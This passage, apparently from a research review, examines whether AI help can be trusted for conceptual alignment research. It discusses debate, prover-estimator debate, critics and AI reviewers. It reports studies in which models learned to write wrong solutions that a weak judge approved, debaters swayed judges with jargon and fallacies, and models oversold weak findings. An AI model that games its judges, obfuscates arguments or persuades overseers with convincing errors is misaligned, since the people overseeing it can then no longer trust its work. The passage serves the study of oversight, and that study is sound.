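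In a larger comparison, *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) tested research agents on 25 topics and scored them separately on writing code, running it and analysing the results. All four versions tested scored lowest on analysis. The fully automatic version of the developers' own system scored 0.94 out of 1 for writing code but 0.44 for analysis, which rose to 0.52 with human help. The developers write that a rival system "tends to oversell weak findings". They were evaluating their own product, and scores for different skills aren't strictly comparable, but the low analysis scores fit the findings of Kirgis and colleagues.

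### The difference that remains

Together, these studies suggest that the conclusions empirical papers draw about more capable AIs should be grouped with conceptual arguments. Many errors in empirical papers are easy to expose with another experiment. But a mistake in extrapolating from a sound experiment to a more capable AI is almost as hard to expose as a mistake in a conceptual argument.

| | Mistake in an experiment | Wrong conclusion about a more capable AI | Mistake in a conceptual argument |
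|---|---|---|---|
| What exposes it | Rerunning the experiment, new data or a look at the code | A critic, or the behaviour of the more capable AI | A critic, or later events |
| How soon | Hours to months | Perhaps only after deployment | Months, years or never |
| Cost of finding it | From tens of dollars to a few thousand in these studies | Expert time, or the harm the AI does | Expert time, or the harm from relying on the argument |
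| What people may build on it meanwhile | Further papers and training methods | A decision to deploy | A whole research programme, or the design of an AI |

The second and third columns differ. Conclusions from experiments start from checkable facts, so critics at least know what the argument has to explain. If the next model is only slightly more capable, developers may also find out fairly soon and safely whether the conclusion was right. An argument about superintelligence has neither advantage. The problem is therefore still worse for conceptual research on average, but the advantage of empirical research shrinks as its conclusions reach further beyond the systems researchers have tested.

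When experiments are easy to repeat, replication can also remove the more visible errors and leave the less visible ones. If a developer has agents repeat every experiment, they will expose many experimental mistakes, but not mistakes about what the results imply for a stronger AI. The developer will have fewer bad papers. But if it takes successful replications as evidence that the conclusions are also right, it may trust the remaining bad papers more than it did before.

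Researchers can make some of these judgements testable by committing to them in advance. A reader of Carlsmith's essay recalled the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that many experts later claimed to have given an outcome a higher probability than they had. The reader feared that experts who disagree about AI would each say that any new result supported their own side, and proposed that two such experts agree on an experiment for which they predict different results, let a neutral team run it and have the loser concede publicly. The same method could test rival views of what an alignment experiment implies, as long as those views make different predictions about a system that researchers can safely run. It could not test two theories that agree about every current model and disagree only about superintelligence.

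## Whether skill on checkable problems carries over to conceptual work

When people can't settle a question by experiment, they might still trust an AI's opinion on it if the AI has an excellent record on questions they can check. How much they should trust it depends on whether the skill behind that record carries over to questions they can't check.

### Breakthroughs in other fields

A commenter on Wentworth's 2025 post suggested that people will know AIs can produce more than slop once they are solving long-standing puzzles in physics and biology and making surprising, testable predictions. Wentworth replied that he expects the same AIs to make real breakthroughs in those fields and still produce slop in alignment.

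He thinks hard-to-check problems differ systematically from easy-to-check ones, so it should not be very surprising if ability fails to carry over. Evaluators have predictable biases on hard-to-check problems, and training rewards answers that appeal to those biases. He says the pattern is already visible, because models do their most impressive work in mathematics and programming contests and produce more slop as checking gets harder.

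The point about training is the most specific, and Wen, Zhong and colleagues demonstrated the selection effect it describes. The visible pattern of poorer performance on hard-to-check questions is weaker evidence, because these questions also tend to be vaguer and to come with fewer good examples. A model might therefore do badly on them whatever its training rewarded.

A breakthrough in physics would show that an AI can think well about some problems, but not whether it thinks equally well when nobody can check its answers. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the skill carries over, and expects the AI to be right about 90% of conceptual questions if it does and 20% if it doesn't. The developer should then expect the AI to be right 55% of the time. Another hundred breakthroughs in physics would hardly change that figure, because an AI whose skill doesn't carry over would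 make them too.

### Whether slop is only weakness

Some people doubt that slop is a separate problem from AI not being good enough yet. Commenters debated this under *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025), a post in which the alignment researcher Abram Demski called Wentworth's story plausible and asked what would prevent it. One commenter thought that "AI that produces slop" was almost synonymous with AI that doesn't work very well. The commenter asked why an AI whose safety ideas sound good but fail wouldn't also have failing ideas for improving itself, in which case it would never get anyone to superintelligence.

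Demski replied that developers can quickly test the immediate effects of a self-improvement idea and discard the ones that don't work. If an AI's ideas were right one time in twenty in every field, a capabilities team could try twenty of them and keep the good one. An alignment team with twenty conceptual proposals would also have one good one, but might not know which it was.

Demski prefers to distinguish short-term from long-term effects rather than capabilities from alignment. An AI can get plenty of feedback on whether a change helps this week, but very little on its effects two years later. A capabilities idea that appears to work can therefore have a hidden flaw too.

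Demski thinks an AI that extrapolates badly may be excellent at a wide range of tasks and fail abruptly just outside that range. People test it inside the range and assume it is just as competent outside. He once watched a developer try a tool that builds whole applications from a short description. The developer called it magic after a few simple examples, then lost enthusiasm over the next few hours and concluded that the tool mostly suited the examples people try first. Demski expects later tools to impress people for days or weeks without any real improvement in extrapolation, and he fears cases where people notice the fault only after months or years. These are one anecdote and a forecast, but they explain how a model could keep improving on every test while its users remained just as likely to overestimate it.

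The commenter who equated slop with weakness wasn't reassured that better models would fix it. The commenter expected people to learn how to build a superintelligence before they learned how to align one, because only building it allows trial and error. In the commenter's view, early AI assistants would fail to solve alignment in time, and it would hardly matter whether they wrote convincing nonsense or answered "I don't know", because developers would go ahead anyway. Demski conceded that his position partly depends on "I don't know" being a much better answer than convincing nonsense. It is better only if the developer cares about its own AI's assessment of whether it is safe to proceed.

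### A shared interest with capabilities research

Demski concludes that alignment and capabilities researchers share an interest in making AI less prone to convincing errors. People worried about AI risk have often kept quiet about ideas that could make AI more capable, but he thinks ideas of this kind might be worth publishing.

Demski illustrates this with an imaginary technique that lets a language model apply knowledge from one context to almost every other. In one version, its inventors keep it secret. Two years later, a model argues so persuasively for inadequate safety measures that everyone adopts them, and humanity dies out. In the other version, they publish it and AI progress speeds up, but the model assesses its safety proposals realistically. Demski admits that the technique is unrealistically good.

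The commenter objected that the ability to understand complicated subjects correctly is the main thing AI still lacks before it becomes dangerous, so every day gained for safety research would bring the danger a day closer. The commenter wrote that if alignment researchers only needed better AI, they could hibernate for six months and then get back to work, which obviously wouldn't help. Another participant, defending Demski's view, had in mind something more like three days gained for each day lost. Nobody in the exchange had evidence for either ratio.

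The commenter also argued that AI must become better at extrapolating before it can become superintelligent, so the improvement will come whether or not safety researchers work on it. That may well be true, but if the improvement comes only shortly before superintelligence, there will be almost no time to use reliable AI for alignment research. People who expect slop to fade as models improve therefore also need a reason to think it will fade early enough.

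### True tasks and training proxies

Developers might try to get the improvement sooner by training for it, but this is hard when nobody can score the work they want. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish the "true task", which the developer wants the agent to do, from a "training proxy", a related task that is easier to train for. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests.

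There is some reason to hope that training an agent to predict test results would also make it better at designing experiments, because an agent that predicts the results well may have learned why models behave as they do. But the training only provides information about behaviour in those tests, so if the tests measure honesty badly, an agent could predict every result and still design bad experiments. The developer also can't directly measure whether the skill carried over, since that would require scoring the experiments the agent designs.

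Another hope is that reinforcement learning on an ever wider range of mostly checkable tasks will eventually produce good judgement in every domain. Bowkis and colleagues cite a 2026 interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for this view. One argument for it is that models already write well, even though no program can score good writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can recognise good writing, so training on human feedback explains the skill better than transfer from checkable tasks does. Their reply removes one piece of evidence for broad transfer but doesn't show that transfer fails.

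One forum commenter took a middle position, arguing that companies that want AI to replace workers need correct answers more than flattering ones, so they will pay for models that can identify when their answers are uncertain. The commenter thought much of this ability would apply to any question, including how hard alignment is, but admitted that in the studies they had reviewed, models' signals of uncertainty carried over only somewhat to other kinds of questions.

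As a partial answer to the measurement problem, Carlsmith suggests training a model on one level of problems, testing it on a second and inferring how it will do on a third. The developer can check answers at the first two levels but not the third. If the model does well on the second level without having trained on it, the developer has some evidence that its skill extends beyond its training.

How well scores on levels 1 and 2 predict a score on level 3 depends on how the levels differ. A model that gets 95% of level 1 and 85% of level 2 right could get 75% of level 3 right, if accuracy drops by about the same amount at each step, but it could also get 30%. Between levels 2 and 3, the problems go from ones people can check to ones they can't, and Wentworth expects skill to stop carrying over at that point.

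A developer could make the test more informative by filling level 2 with questions that ordinary raters get wrong and that only a slow, expensive investigation can settle. A model that had learned to please raters would do badly on these questions, but one that had learned to reason well might not. The developer would also have to avoid using level 2 to choose between many training methods, because the chosen method might then be one that suits those particular questions.

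Finished research projects could supply some of the questions. Bowkis and colleagues suggest comparing different training proxies on projects whose results came out after the model's training data ends. More such projects exist for weaker models with older training data, but results from a weak model may be poor evidence about a strong one.

### What progress in mathematics shows

Mathematics is a natural place to look for transfer, since models have improved so much at it and some conceptual alignment research is partly mathematical. In early 2025 Demski found AI proofs worse than useless, because they looked plausible but, on close reading, one of the steps assumed the conclusion. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs fooled him for a while, and he needed longer to find the holes in proofs by OpenAI's o1. These errors puzzled him, because he would have expected a model fluent in the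 subject to write valid steps that never reached the conclusion, rather than clever but invalid ones. Bowkis and colleagues cite similarly compelling but false proofs reported in the "Gödel Test", a 2025 paper by Moran Feldman and Amin Karbasi on whether language models can prove easy conjectures.

Those models are now far out of date, but the BrokenArXiv scores showed that even within mathematics, a newer model can be good at answering questions and poor at noticing false statements. GPT-5.5's much better score suggests that developers can close such a gap, though testers could see this one because they knew which statements were false.

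Mathematicians can also have a computer check a proof, an option philosophers lack for their arguments. A colleague of Demski's predicted that a later model would write proofs with flaws too subtle for Demski to find without a team of mathematicians. Demski answered that he could ask the model for a version that a computer can check, and count it as a failure if the model couldn't provide one.

Better mathematical AI could therefore help alignment theory even if its skill doesn't transfer to philosophy. Demski studies when one agent can justifiably trust another, and he thinks AI could already contribute to this work if it invented fewer false proofs. When another researcher asked whether mathematics was the only bottleneck, he said there was important conceptual work too. The other researcher was much more pessimistic about getting AI to find good formal descriptions of ideas than about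 getting it to prove theorems. If that is right, progress in mathematical AI will speed up the work that people can already check and leave them with more theorems whose definitions they still have to judge.

### Tests on philosophical arguments

The most relevant evidence on conceptual reasoning comes from philosophy. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) collected 951 critiques of positions on subjects including AI safety, decision theory and ethics. They rated how good each critique was, rather than whether the position was true, because people find it easier to agree on the quality of an objection than on a philosophical conclusion. Emery Cooper rated nearly all of the critiques, and others rated some.

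Cooper and colleagues then asked language models to rate the same critiques. The score below, where lower is better, reflects how often a model puts two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, with more weight on pairs that Cooper had rated far apart.

| Rater | Weighted ranking error |
|---|---|
| Random ratings | 0.173 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 0.158 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.146 |
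| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 0.127 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0.080 |

GPT-3.5 was barely better than chance, and less than two years later GPT-5 made fewer than half as many weighted errors as random ratings would. This is the best support here for the view that the problem goes away as models become more capable. But newer models have had more training of every kind, so we can't tell from the trend whether practice on checkable problems caused the improvement.

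Cooper and colleagues also compared ten pairs of models with and without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. Extended reasoning helped in six pairs, hurt in three and made no difference in one. Scores within a pair never differed by more than 0.015, which is within their uncertainty. The researchers' best guess is that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and coding, and that the training doesn't generalise to conceptual questions.

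The comparison doesn't fully support that guess. Six of the pairs each compared a single model with extended reasoning on and off, so both versions had the same training. The other four pairs compared separately trained models and are better evidence. The differences there were just as small, but all eight of those models scored fairly close to chance, so the result may not hold for stronger ones.

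Claude Opus 4 made one of the worst mistakes when it rated a critique of an argument that is supposed to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The critique was that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong because that premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes. The moral claim is in the second premise, which implies that Bertie ought to do whatever she thinks he ought to do. Three human raters gave the critique between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and praised its insight.

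Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. Worked examples can make the model reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these mistakes. So models may fail partly because they don't use an ability they have, which would fit both Wentworth's account and the more hopeful one.

The scores may also overstate the models' ability. In this dataset, critiques by AI tend to be weak, and long critiques by the researchers themselves are almost always strong, so a model could do well partly by recognising the researchers' writing style.

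Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, tested a skill even closer to alignment theory, where researchers often try to define ideas such as agency precisely. One copy of a model looks for a case that a definition gets wrong, another repairs the definition, and the process repeats. For example, if a game is defined as an activity done for fun, a professional poker player who isn't enjoying himself is a counterexample, because poker is still a game.

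Five people with philosophical training, including the two researchers, judged 60 counterexamples written by Claude Opus 4.5. On average they accepted 32%, while Opus 4.5 accepted 60%. Judging from the detailed counts, it agreed with about 88% of the human raters' acceptances but only about 53% of their rejections. It was therefore much too lenient a reviewer of philosophical objections by human standards, though the humans often disagreed with one another.

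In longer chains that mixed three other models, definitions grew from 11 words to 95 on average over 50 rounds, but their accuracy, as rated by Opus 4.5, stopped improving after the second round. The models tended to add special cases instead of finding a better idea. The share of valid counterexamples fell from 48% to 9%. An alignment proposal that had been through 50 such rounds would look thoroughly tested, with a clause to answer every objection, but it might be no better than it was after the second.

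Drucker and Mahowald didn't have people play the same game, so we don't know whether philosophers would have done better in 50 quick rounds. Two of the three models in the mixed chains, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were already old. Valid counterexamples also became rarer when Opus 4.5 played alone, which is partly to be expected as a definition improves.

Neither study isolates the effect of training on checkable problems. A better test would train a model further on mathematics alone and compare its judgement of conceptual arguments before and after. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) makes a similar before-and-after comparison using a related dataset of 763 critiques, but with a different kind of training. Such comparisons need care. In this one, most of one model's answers initially hit the length limit mid-reasoning, and the researchers had to repeat the test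 with a higher limit.

If training on mathematics did improve a model's scores, the developer would know that the model had become better at recognising good objections that human raters also recognise. The scores wouldn't show whether it had also become better at thinking of objections that every rater had missed, because a dataset of human ratings can't measure that.

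## Whether AI assistance can make conceptual work checkable

People may not be able to trust an AI's verdict on a conceptual argument, but the AI can still help them judge it themselves. A reviewer who would never have thought of the toddler in the self-driving car can see the force of the example once somebody mentions it. The idea behind scalable oversight is that an AI could supply such examples, so that the reviewer has an easier question to answer than whether the whole argument is right.

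Suppose a developer's reviewers receive the off-switch paper without its section on fallible overseers. They have to decide whether an AI that is uncertain about human preferences will let people switch it off. An AI assistant could help by listing hidden assumptions, splitting the argument into smaller claims, debating another AI, or formalizing the mathematics so that a computer can check it.

### Checking the off-switch argument with AI help

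An AI critic would list everything the conclusion depends on. A good list would include the assumptions that the overseer rarely errs, that the AI stays uncertain, that the human is its only source of information about what the human wants, and that the programmers represented human values correctly. Reviewers then wouldn't have to think of the fatal assumption themselves. But a thorough critic would also list that the overseer must be awake and the switch must work, so reviewers would still have to recognise which assumptions matter.

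Long lists also make reviewers reject sound papers. Suppose the critic lists 20 assumptions per paper, the list for a flawed paper includes the fatal one 80% of the time, and reviewers recognise it in 90% of those cases. Suppose they also mistake each harmless assumption for a fatal one 5% of the time. They would reject about 90% of flawed papers, but also 64% of sound ones.

Decomposition means people judge the claims separately and then combine their answers. One reviewer can check the algebra, another can estimate how often overseers make mistakes, and a third can consider whether a trained AI would stay uncertain. Each question is narrower than the original, but experts may still disagree on those that require judgement. Decomposition is still useful if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole. Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how far this is true in alignment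 research.

Combining the answers is difficult too. If reviewers think each of four necessary assumptions has a 90% chance of holding, and the assumptions are independent, the probability that all four hold is about 66%. If they are correlated, the probability could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. Reviewers can also only divide up the claims that somebody has listed, so they won't be asked to estimate the likelihood of a failure nobody has thought of, such as the sign error made by the programmer in Carey's example.

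In a debate, one AI defends the conclusion, another attacks it, and a human judge decides which is right. The attacker can focus on one decisive step, such as the assumption that the overseer errs less often than the AI, and offer the toddler as a counterexample. The defender might answer that designers can keep the AI very uncertain, and the attacker might reply that such an AI would be much less useful. The judge then only has to decide whether a capable AI could sometimes know better than its overseer, which most people could do.

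The defender can point out that all the algebra in the off-switch paper is correct. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a similar problem from trials with human debaters, who could mislead a judge with claims that were each true. Their solution was to let the opponent also dispute whether the claims together support the answer. The attacker should raise this question about the off-switch paper.

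Debate works best when the dispute ends in something the judge can look up. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of an AI that writes a large change to a program while another AI looks for faults. Their dispute might come down to which version of a software library is in use, and a human can check that without understanding the rest of the code. In a dispute over Carey's objection, however, the attacker would say that a programmer might make a sign error, and the defender would say that engineers would catch it. The debate would have made the question much smaller, but the judge would still have to guess how people will build systems that don't exist yet.

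Partial formalisation leaves that question to people and has a computer check the mathematics. If someone writes the off-switch theorem in a formal language, a program can check every line of the proof. It will also reject the proof unless every premise used is explicit, so the assumption that the overseer is perfectly rational would have to be stated. However, the theorem treats *U* as a number and the AI's belief as a probability distribution. It doesn't include the premise that a trained neural network contains anything like these, so checking the proof won't show whether one does.

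### Arguments too large to search

The off-switch argument is short enough for an attacker to examine every assumption. Barnes and Christiano found that debate can fail when an argument is much longer. In their trials on physics questions, a debater defending a wrong answer could often build an argument with many steps, where a few were false but neither debater knew which. They call this an obfuscated argument.

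Their simplest illustration is a dispute over whether a very large number has prime factors. One debater says that it has none below some value *X* and none above it. The opponent can show with a standard test that the number does have factors, so at least one of the two claims must be false. But to say which one, the opponent would have to find a factor, which takes far too much computation. Splitting the claims into smaller ranges doesn't help. The first debater can also say that the proof behind the test must contain an error somewhere. A judge who checks a few steps of either argument will almost certainly find them correct. If one step in 1,000 is false and the judge checks 50, the chance of finding it is 5%.

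Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because the two arguments look so different that a judge could probably learn to distrust one of them. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. A debater builds such an argument by repeatedly picking supporting claims that are probably true if the answer is right and about as likely to be true as false if it is wrong. After many such claims, a debater with a wrong answer will have assumed several false ones without knowing which they are. An AI with no wish to deceive might do the same if it supports its theory with many plausible claims that it can't check.

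Judges can't reject arguments just for being long, because correct ones can be long too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of each of two honest arguments, and each already had around 30 questions and answers. Judges often needed to be at least 99% sure of an individual answer to reach the right verdict. Barnes and Christiano also point out that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of a claim even when they can't write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. This is probably true of many judgements in alignment theory.

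Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a remedy called prover-estimator debate. One AI, the prover, breaks its answer down into claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then says whether an estimate is too high or too low, and picks a claim to continue with. At the end, a human judges one small claim. The prover earns a reward for identifying errors in the estimates.

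If the prover makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither AI can identify the false one, the estimator can assign each claim a 90% chance of being true and still judge the overall answer wrong. Whichever claim the prover picks will probably be true, so the estimate for it is off by only 0.1. If the prover does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01. The prover therefore gains very little by hiding a mistake that it can't locate itself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can achieve this in general with not much more compute than the prover, as long as each answer is divided into only a few claims at a time.

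However, a prover with a correct answer can lose, because the estimator can cast a little doubt on many claims at once. To guarantee that the correct answer wins, Brown-Cohen and colleagues need an assumption called stability, meaning that small errors in the claims have only a limited effect on the conclusion. They measure stability with a number *ρ*. If each claim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of changing.

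In their example, two-thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, and the question is what most studies find. Here *ρ* is 4, so if each study has at most a 2% chance of being wrong, the answer has at most an 8% chance of changing. By contrast, an argument with 100 necessary steps has a *ρ* of 100, so a 1% doubt about each step could be enough to undermine the conclusion completely.

The guarantee also requires that the prover can answer every sub-question correctly and that the human is right about the last one. If a correct argument isn't stable, the method errs on the side of rejecting it, which is the safer mistake for a developer deciding whether to build something dangerous. But if most good arguments in alignment theory depend on long chains of necessary steps, the developer would be able to accept very few of them.

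This proof shows how mathematics can help. An earlier preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. The last three of the paper's six authors found the error and fixed it by using the separate probability of each claim instead. People can find and repair a mistake like that by checking the proof, but they can't check in the same way whether real arguments about AI safety are stable.

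### How debate has worked in experiments

Researchers have mostly tested debate on questions with known answers, and the early results conflicted. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the judge couldn't see evidence that the debaters had. That year, a team led by Zachary Kenton let the judges see everything and found weak effects or none. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that part of the gain with hidden evidence came from debaters passing it on, not from judges getting better at checking arguments. Reviewers of a conceptual paper usually have the whole argument in front of them, so the weaker results are more relevant to them.

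Elasky and colleagues then looked for conditions under which debate does help. A strong model answered programming problems or visual logic puzzles, a critic based on the same model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The judge's score combined its success at recognising right and wrong answers. In three of the five pairs of strong and weak models tested, adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points. These judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. In the other two pairs, the critic made no measurable difference.

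Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs of critic and judge where debate failed, the judges treated the critic's opinion as testimony and did much less checking themselves after reading it. One critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and they leave open whether it applies to tasks that no program can verify.

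Both conditions are harder to meet in conceptual research. A developer can find out whether a critic is better than the judge only by comparing them on cases with known answers. A judge can run a program to see whether it fails on the input a critic names, but can only think about whether an assumption is realistic. Drucker and Mahowald's experiment is somewhat encouraging, though, because people accepted about a third of the counterexamples that Claude Opus 4.5 produced. A critic that is wrong two times out of three can still be useful to someone who can recognise the good objections.

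Debate can also improve a model's training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics, rewarding it when a weaker model, acting as judge, approved its solutions. Over training, the judge approved more solutions but fewer were correct, because the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When the researchers also trained the model to criticise solutions and showed the criticism to the judge, the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

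The best accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last figures. The gain was only two points, but accuracy also held up during further training, which matters more when nobody has an answer key for deciding when to stop. This is good evidence against the idea that training on a weak judge's approval must produce errors that the judge misses.

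However, in early runs without a word limit, the critic learned to write very long criticisms and won almost every time, even though many of the solutions must have been correct. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, and they acknowledge that the limit can prevent a critic from explaining a complicated point. The toddler example would fit easily within that limit, but an account of where a hundred-page theory goes wrong might not. With conceptual papers, it would also be harder to notice that the critic was winning unfairly, because nobody would know how often it deserved to win.

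Elasky's and Kenton's teams used only AI judges in these 2026 experiments. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people as well as AI judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft and mirror life. About half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each wrote three short statements, one copy defending the true answer and the other a false one.

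| What the human judges received | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One AI adviser arguing for an assigned answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, followed by a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| A debate, with a panel's votes weighted | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements in the first and last rows were statistically significant. The rise in the third row could easily be due to chance, although Carro and colleagues write that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions. The comparison with a single adviser is a little unfair, since the researchers told the adviser which answer to defend, and in half the sessions that answer was false.

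Debate clearly helped these judges, but they were choosing between two answers, so guessing would have been right half the time. After reading a debate, individual judges were still wrong 42% of the time. That is far from the detection rate a developer would need before relying on an alignment proposal. But the judges were non-experts who read only a few hundred words, and experts with more time would probably do better.

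Debate had mixed effects on the AI judges' accuracy. GPT-5.2's rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. When similar judges discussed their answers, those in a correct minority abandoned their answer more often than those in an incorrect minority corrected theirs. More diverse panels showed the opposite pattern. The result for similar judges is a concern for developers who plan to have several copies of one model deliberate about a safety assessment.

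Debaters can also win by style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, a logical fallacy or extra length. The trick moved verdicts towards the side using it by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The plausible range for this effect was wide, from about 3 to 14 points, and the researchers couldn't establish an effect for any single trick.

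Liu and colleagues used only manipulated debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. But training a debater to win would also select for successful tricks. Only one side used a trick in each debate, and if both debaters were trained, their tricks might cancel out. If they didn't, an 8.6-point advantage for the wrong side would remove about half of the improvement Carro and colleagues found.

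*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes an alternative in which AIs work together instead of trying to win. They reduce a complicated disagreement to a simpler point that a weak judge can verify. This should leave less room for rhetoric, but two AIs that disagree about how a superintelligence would behave may be unable to find a point that anyone can verify.

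### AI reviewers and shared blind spots

A developer might prefer to have an AI review a paper as a journal referee would. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested how well such systems notice bad reasoning. They took nearly 150 papers on AI and language processing, mostly from leading conferences, and had a language model damage the logic of each while changing as little else as possible. One edit changed a claim to outperform certain kinds of earlier system into a claim to outperform all existing models. Others added a conclusion that the experiments didn't support, or weakened a result so that it no longer supported the conclusion.

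Dycke and Gurevych then compared the automatic reviews of the original and damaged papers. If the systems had detected the faults, their reviews of the damaged papers should have been more negative on average, with lower scores and more comments on soundness. They found that the damage had no significant effect on the reviews.

This result is worrying for anyone who wants to use AI reviewers on alignment research, because the evidence against the claims was in the papers, and finding it didn't require outside knowledge or an unusual objection. But the systems date from 2025 or earlier, and some of the inserted faults were fairly small, such as a consistency score changed from 0.907 to 0.807. The researchers also measured the average change in the reviews, not how often a review mentioned the inserted fault. The AI reviewer in Kirgis and colleagues' 2026 experiment did better when it recognised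 that a few failed attempts couldn't prove that no method would work, although that was only one case.

Using several AI reviewers would help if they made different mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) compares small language models as judges of whether answers are correct. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and the best panel of three 89.61%. Three equally good judges whose mistakes were independent would have reached about 97% by majority vote. The panel gained almost nothing because the best judges made mostly the same mistakes, even though they came from two different model families.

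When an AI reviews a theory that it or a copy of it wrote, the reviewer and author may share even more blind spots. If both learned from their training data that a certain assumption is standard, neither has a reason to list it as a hidden assumption. Better models won't necessarily solve this. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier research in which larger models were better critics but also produced work that was harder to criticise. Whether larger models make review easier depends on which effect grows faster, and that may differ between mathematics and philosophy.

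### How to test the methods

Carlsmith thinks AI systems could help find out which of these methods work. If developers can automate empirical research, they can have AI systems run many experiments on critics, debates and other forms of assistance, including forms nobody has thought of yet. Whether a method helped people reach a known answer is an empirical question, even if the work itself is conceptual. He accepts that even the best methods may turn out to help only a little.

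One of his suggestions is to plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who don't notice them, and see whether AI assistance helps. As in the test for sycophancy, researchers would also need a sound version of each argument, to tell whether the assistance improved people's judgement or only made them more suspicious in general.

A good result on planted mistakes would justify using the method to look for similar ones, and would give a rough estimate of the detection rate. It wouldn't justify much confidence that the method finds mistakes that the people doing the planting couldn't have thought of. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a harder version, in which an AI tries to hide errors in a collection of papers and people with AI help try to find them. If the people succeeded, the developer would know that the method works even on errors that an AI of about that ability chose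 for being hard to find. Such errors are closer to the ones we would expect from training on approval.

The test also needs many planted errors. If reviewers with AI help catch all 30 planted errors, their true failure rate could still be almost 10%. In an earlier example, a reviewer needed to reject about 99.9% of flawed proposals for 99% of the accepted ones to be sound. To show that a method is that reliable, reviewers using it would have to catch all of about 3,000 planted errors. Researchers could probably generate that many with AI help, but the errors would have to differ from one another, and someone would have to confirm that each was fatal.

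Researchers could also test AI assistance on completed projects whose results came out after the model's training data ends. In Carlsmith's example, physicists who don't know much about string theory use an AI to try to reproduce recent results in that field. Neither the physicists nor the AI could have remembered the answers, so if they succeeded, it would be reasonable to let similar people use the same AI and method on new problems of that kind. But researchers can only use projects whose results they are confident about, and those tend to come from fields where someone can check the results. Success in string theory would be weaker evidence that the method works in alignment theory.

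Forecasting partly avoids this limitation, because the answer arrives later. Researchers can test whether AI assistance improves people's forecasts of events that the model hasn't seen. Good results would be some of the most direct evidence available about conceptual judgement, but only for questions that are answered within months or a few years. Carlsmith notes that developers could test longer forecasts by training a separate model only on older data, at much greater expense. Researchers could even test whether a model trained only on text from before 2017 helps people find Carey's objection to the off-switch game.

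Carlsmith also suggests building simulated civilisations and having AIs predict what will happen in them or argue about which policies would work. Researchers could then run the simulations to check as many of these claims as they wanted, but someone would have to judge how closely a simulated society resembles a real one.

Carlsmith, and Bowkis and colleagues, also propose testing whether AI help brings novices closer to the experts' verdict on tasks that experts can judge and novices can't. Carro and colleagues ran roughly this kind of experiment. If novices using some method agreed with experts almost all the time, a developer would have reason to think the method can make up for a large gap in knowledge. The developer could then let non-specialists do more of the reviewing, which would also help with the shortage of reviewers.

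The same method may not let experts judge work beyond their own understanding. Novices need help learning things that some people already know, whereas experts reviewing a new theory may need an objection that nobody has thought of. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of average online workers could judge new string theory research, even if they divided the task and listened to AIs debating it. He is more hopeful about judging research at the level of top human experts. Since experts in alignment theory disagree about so much, researchers could begin with narrower questions, such as whether a particular objection is strong.

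Failure on these tests would be easier to interpret than success. If people using the best available method still missed errors that other people had planted, a developer would have little reason to expect them to find subtler ones in a theory about superintelligence. The developer could learn this before relying on any such theory, and the test would take very little effort compared with the harm that relying on a flawed theory could do.
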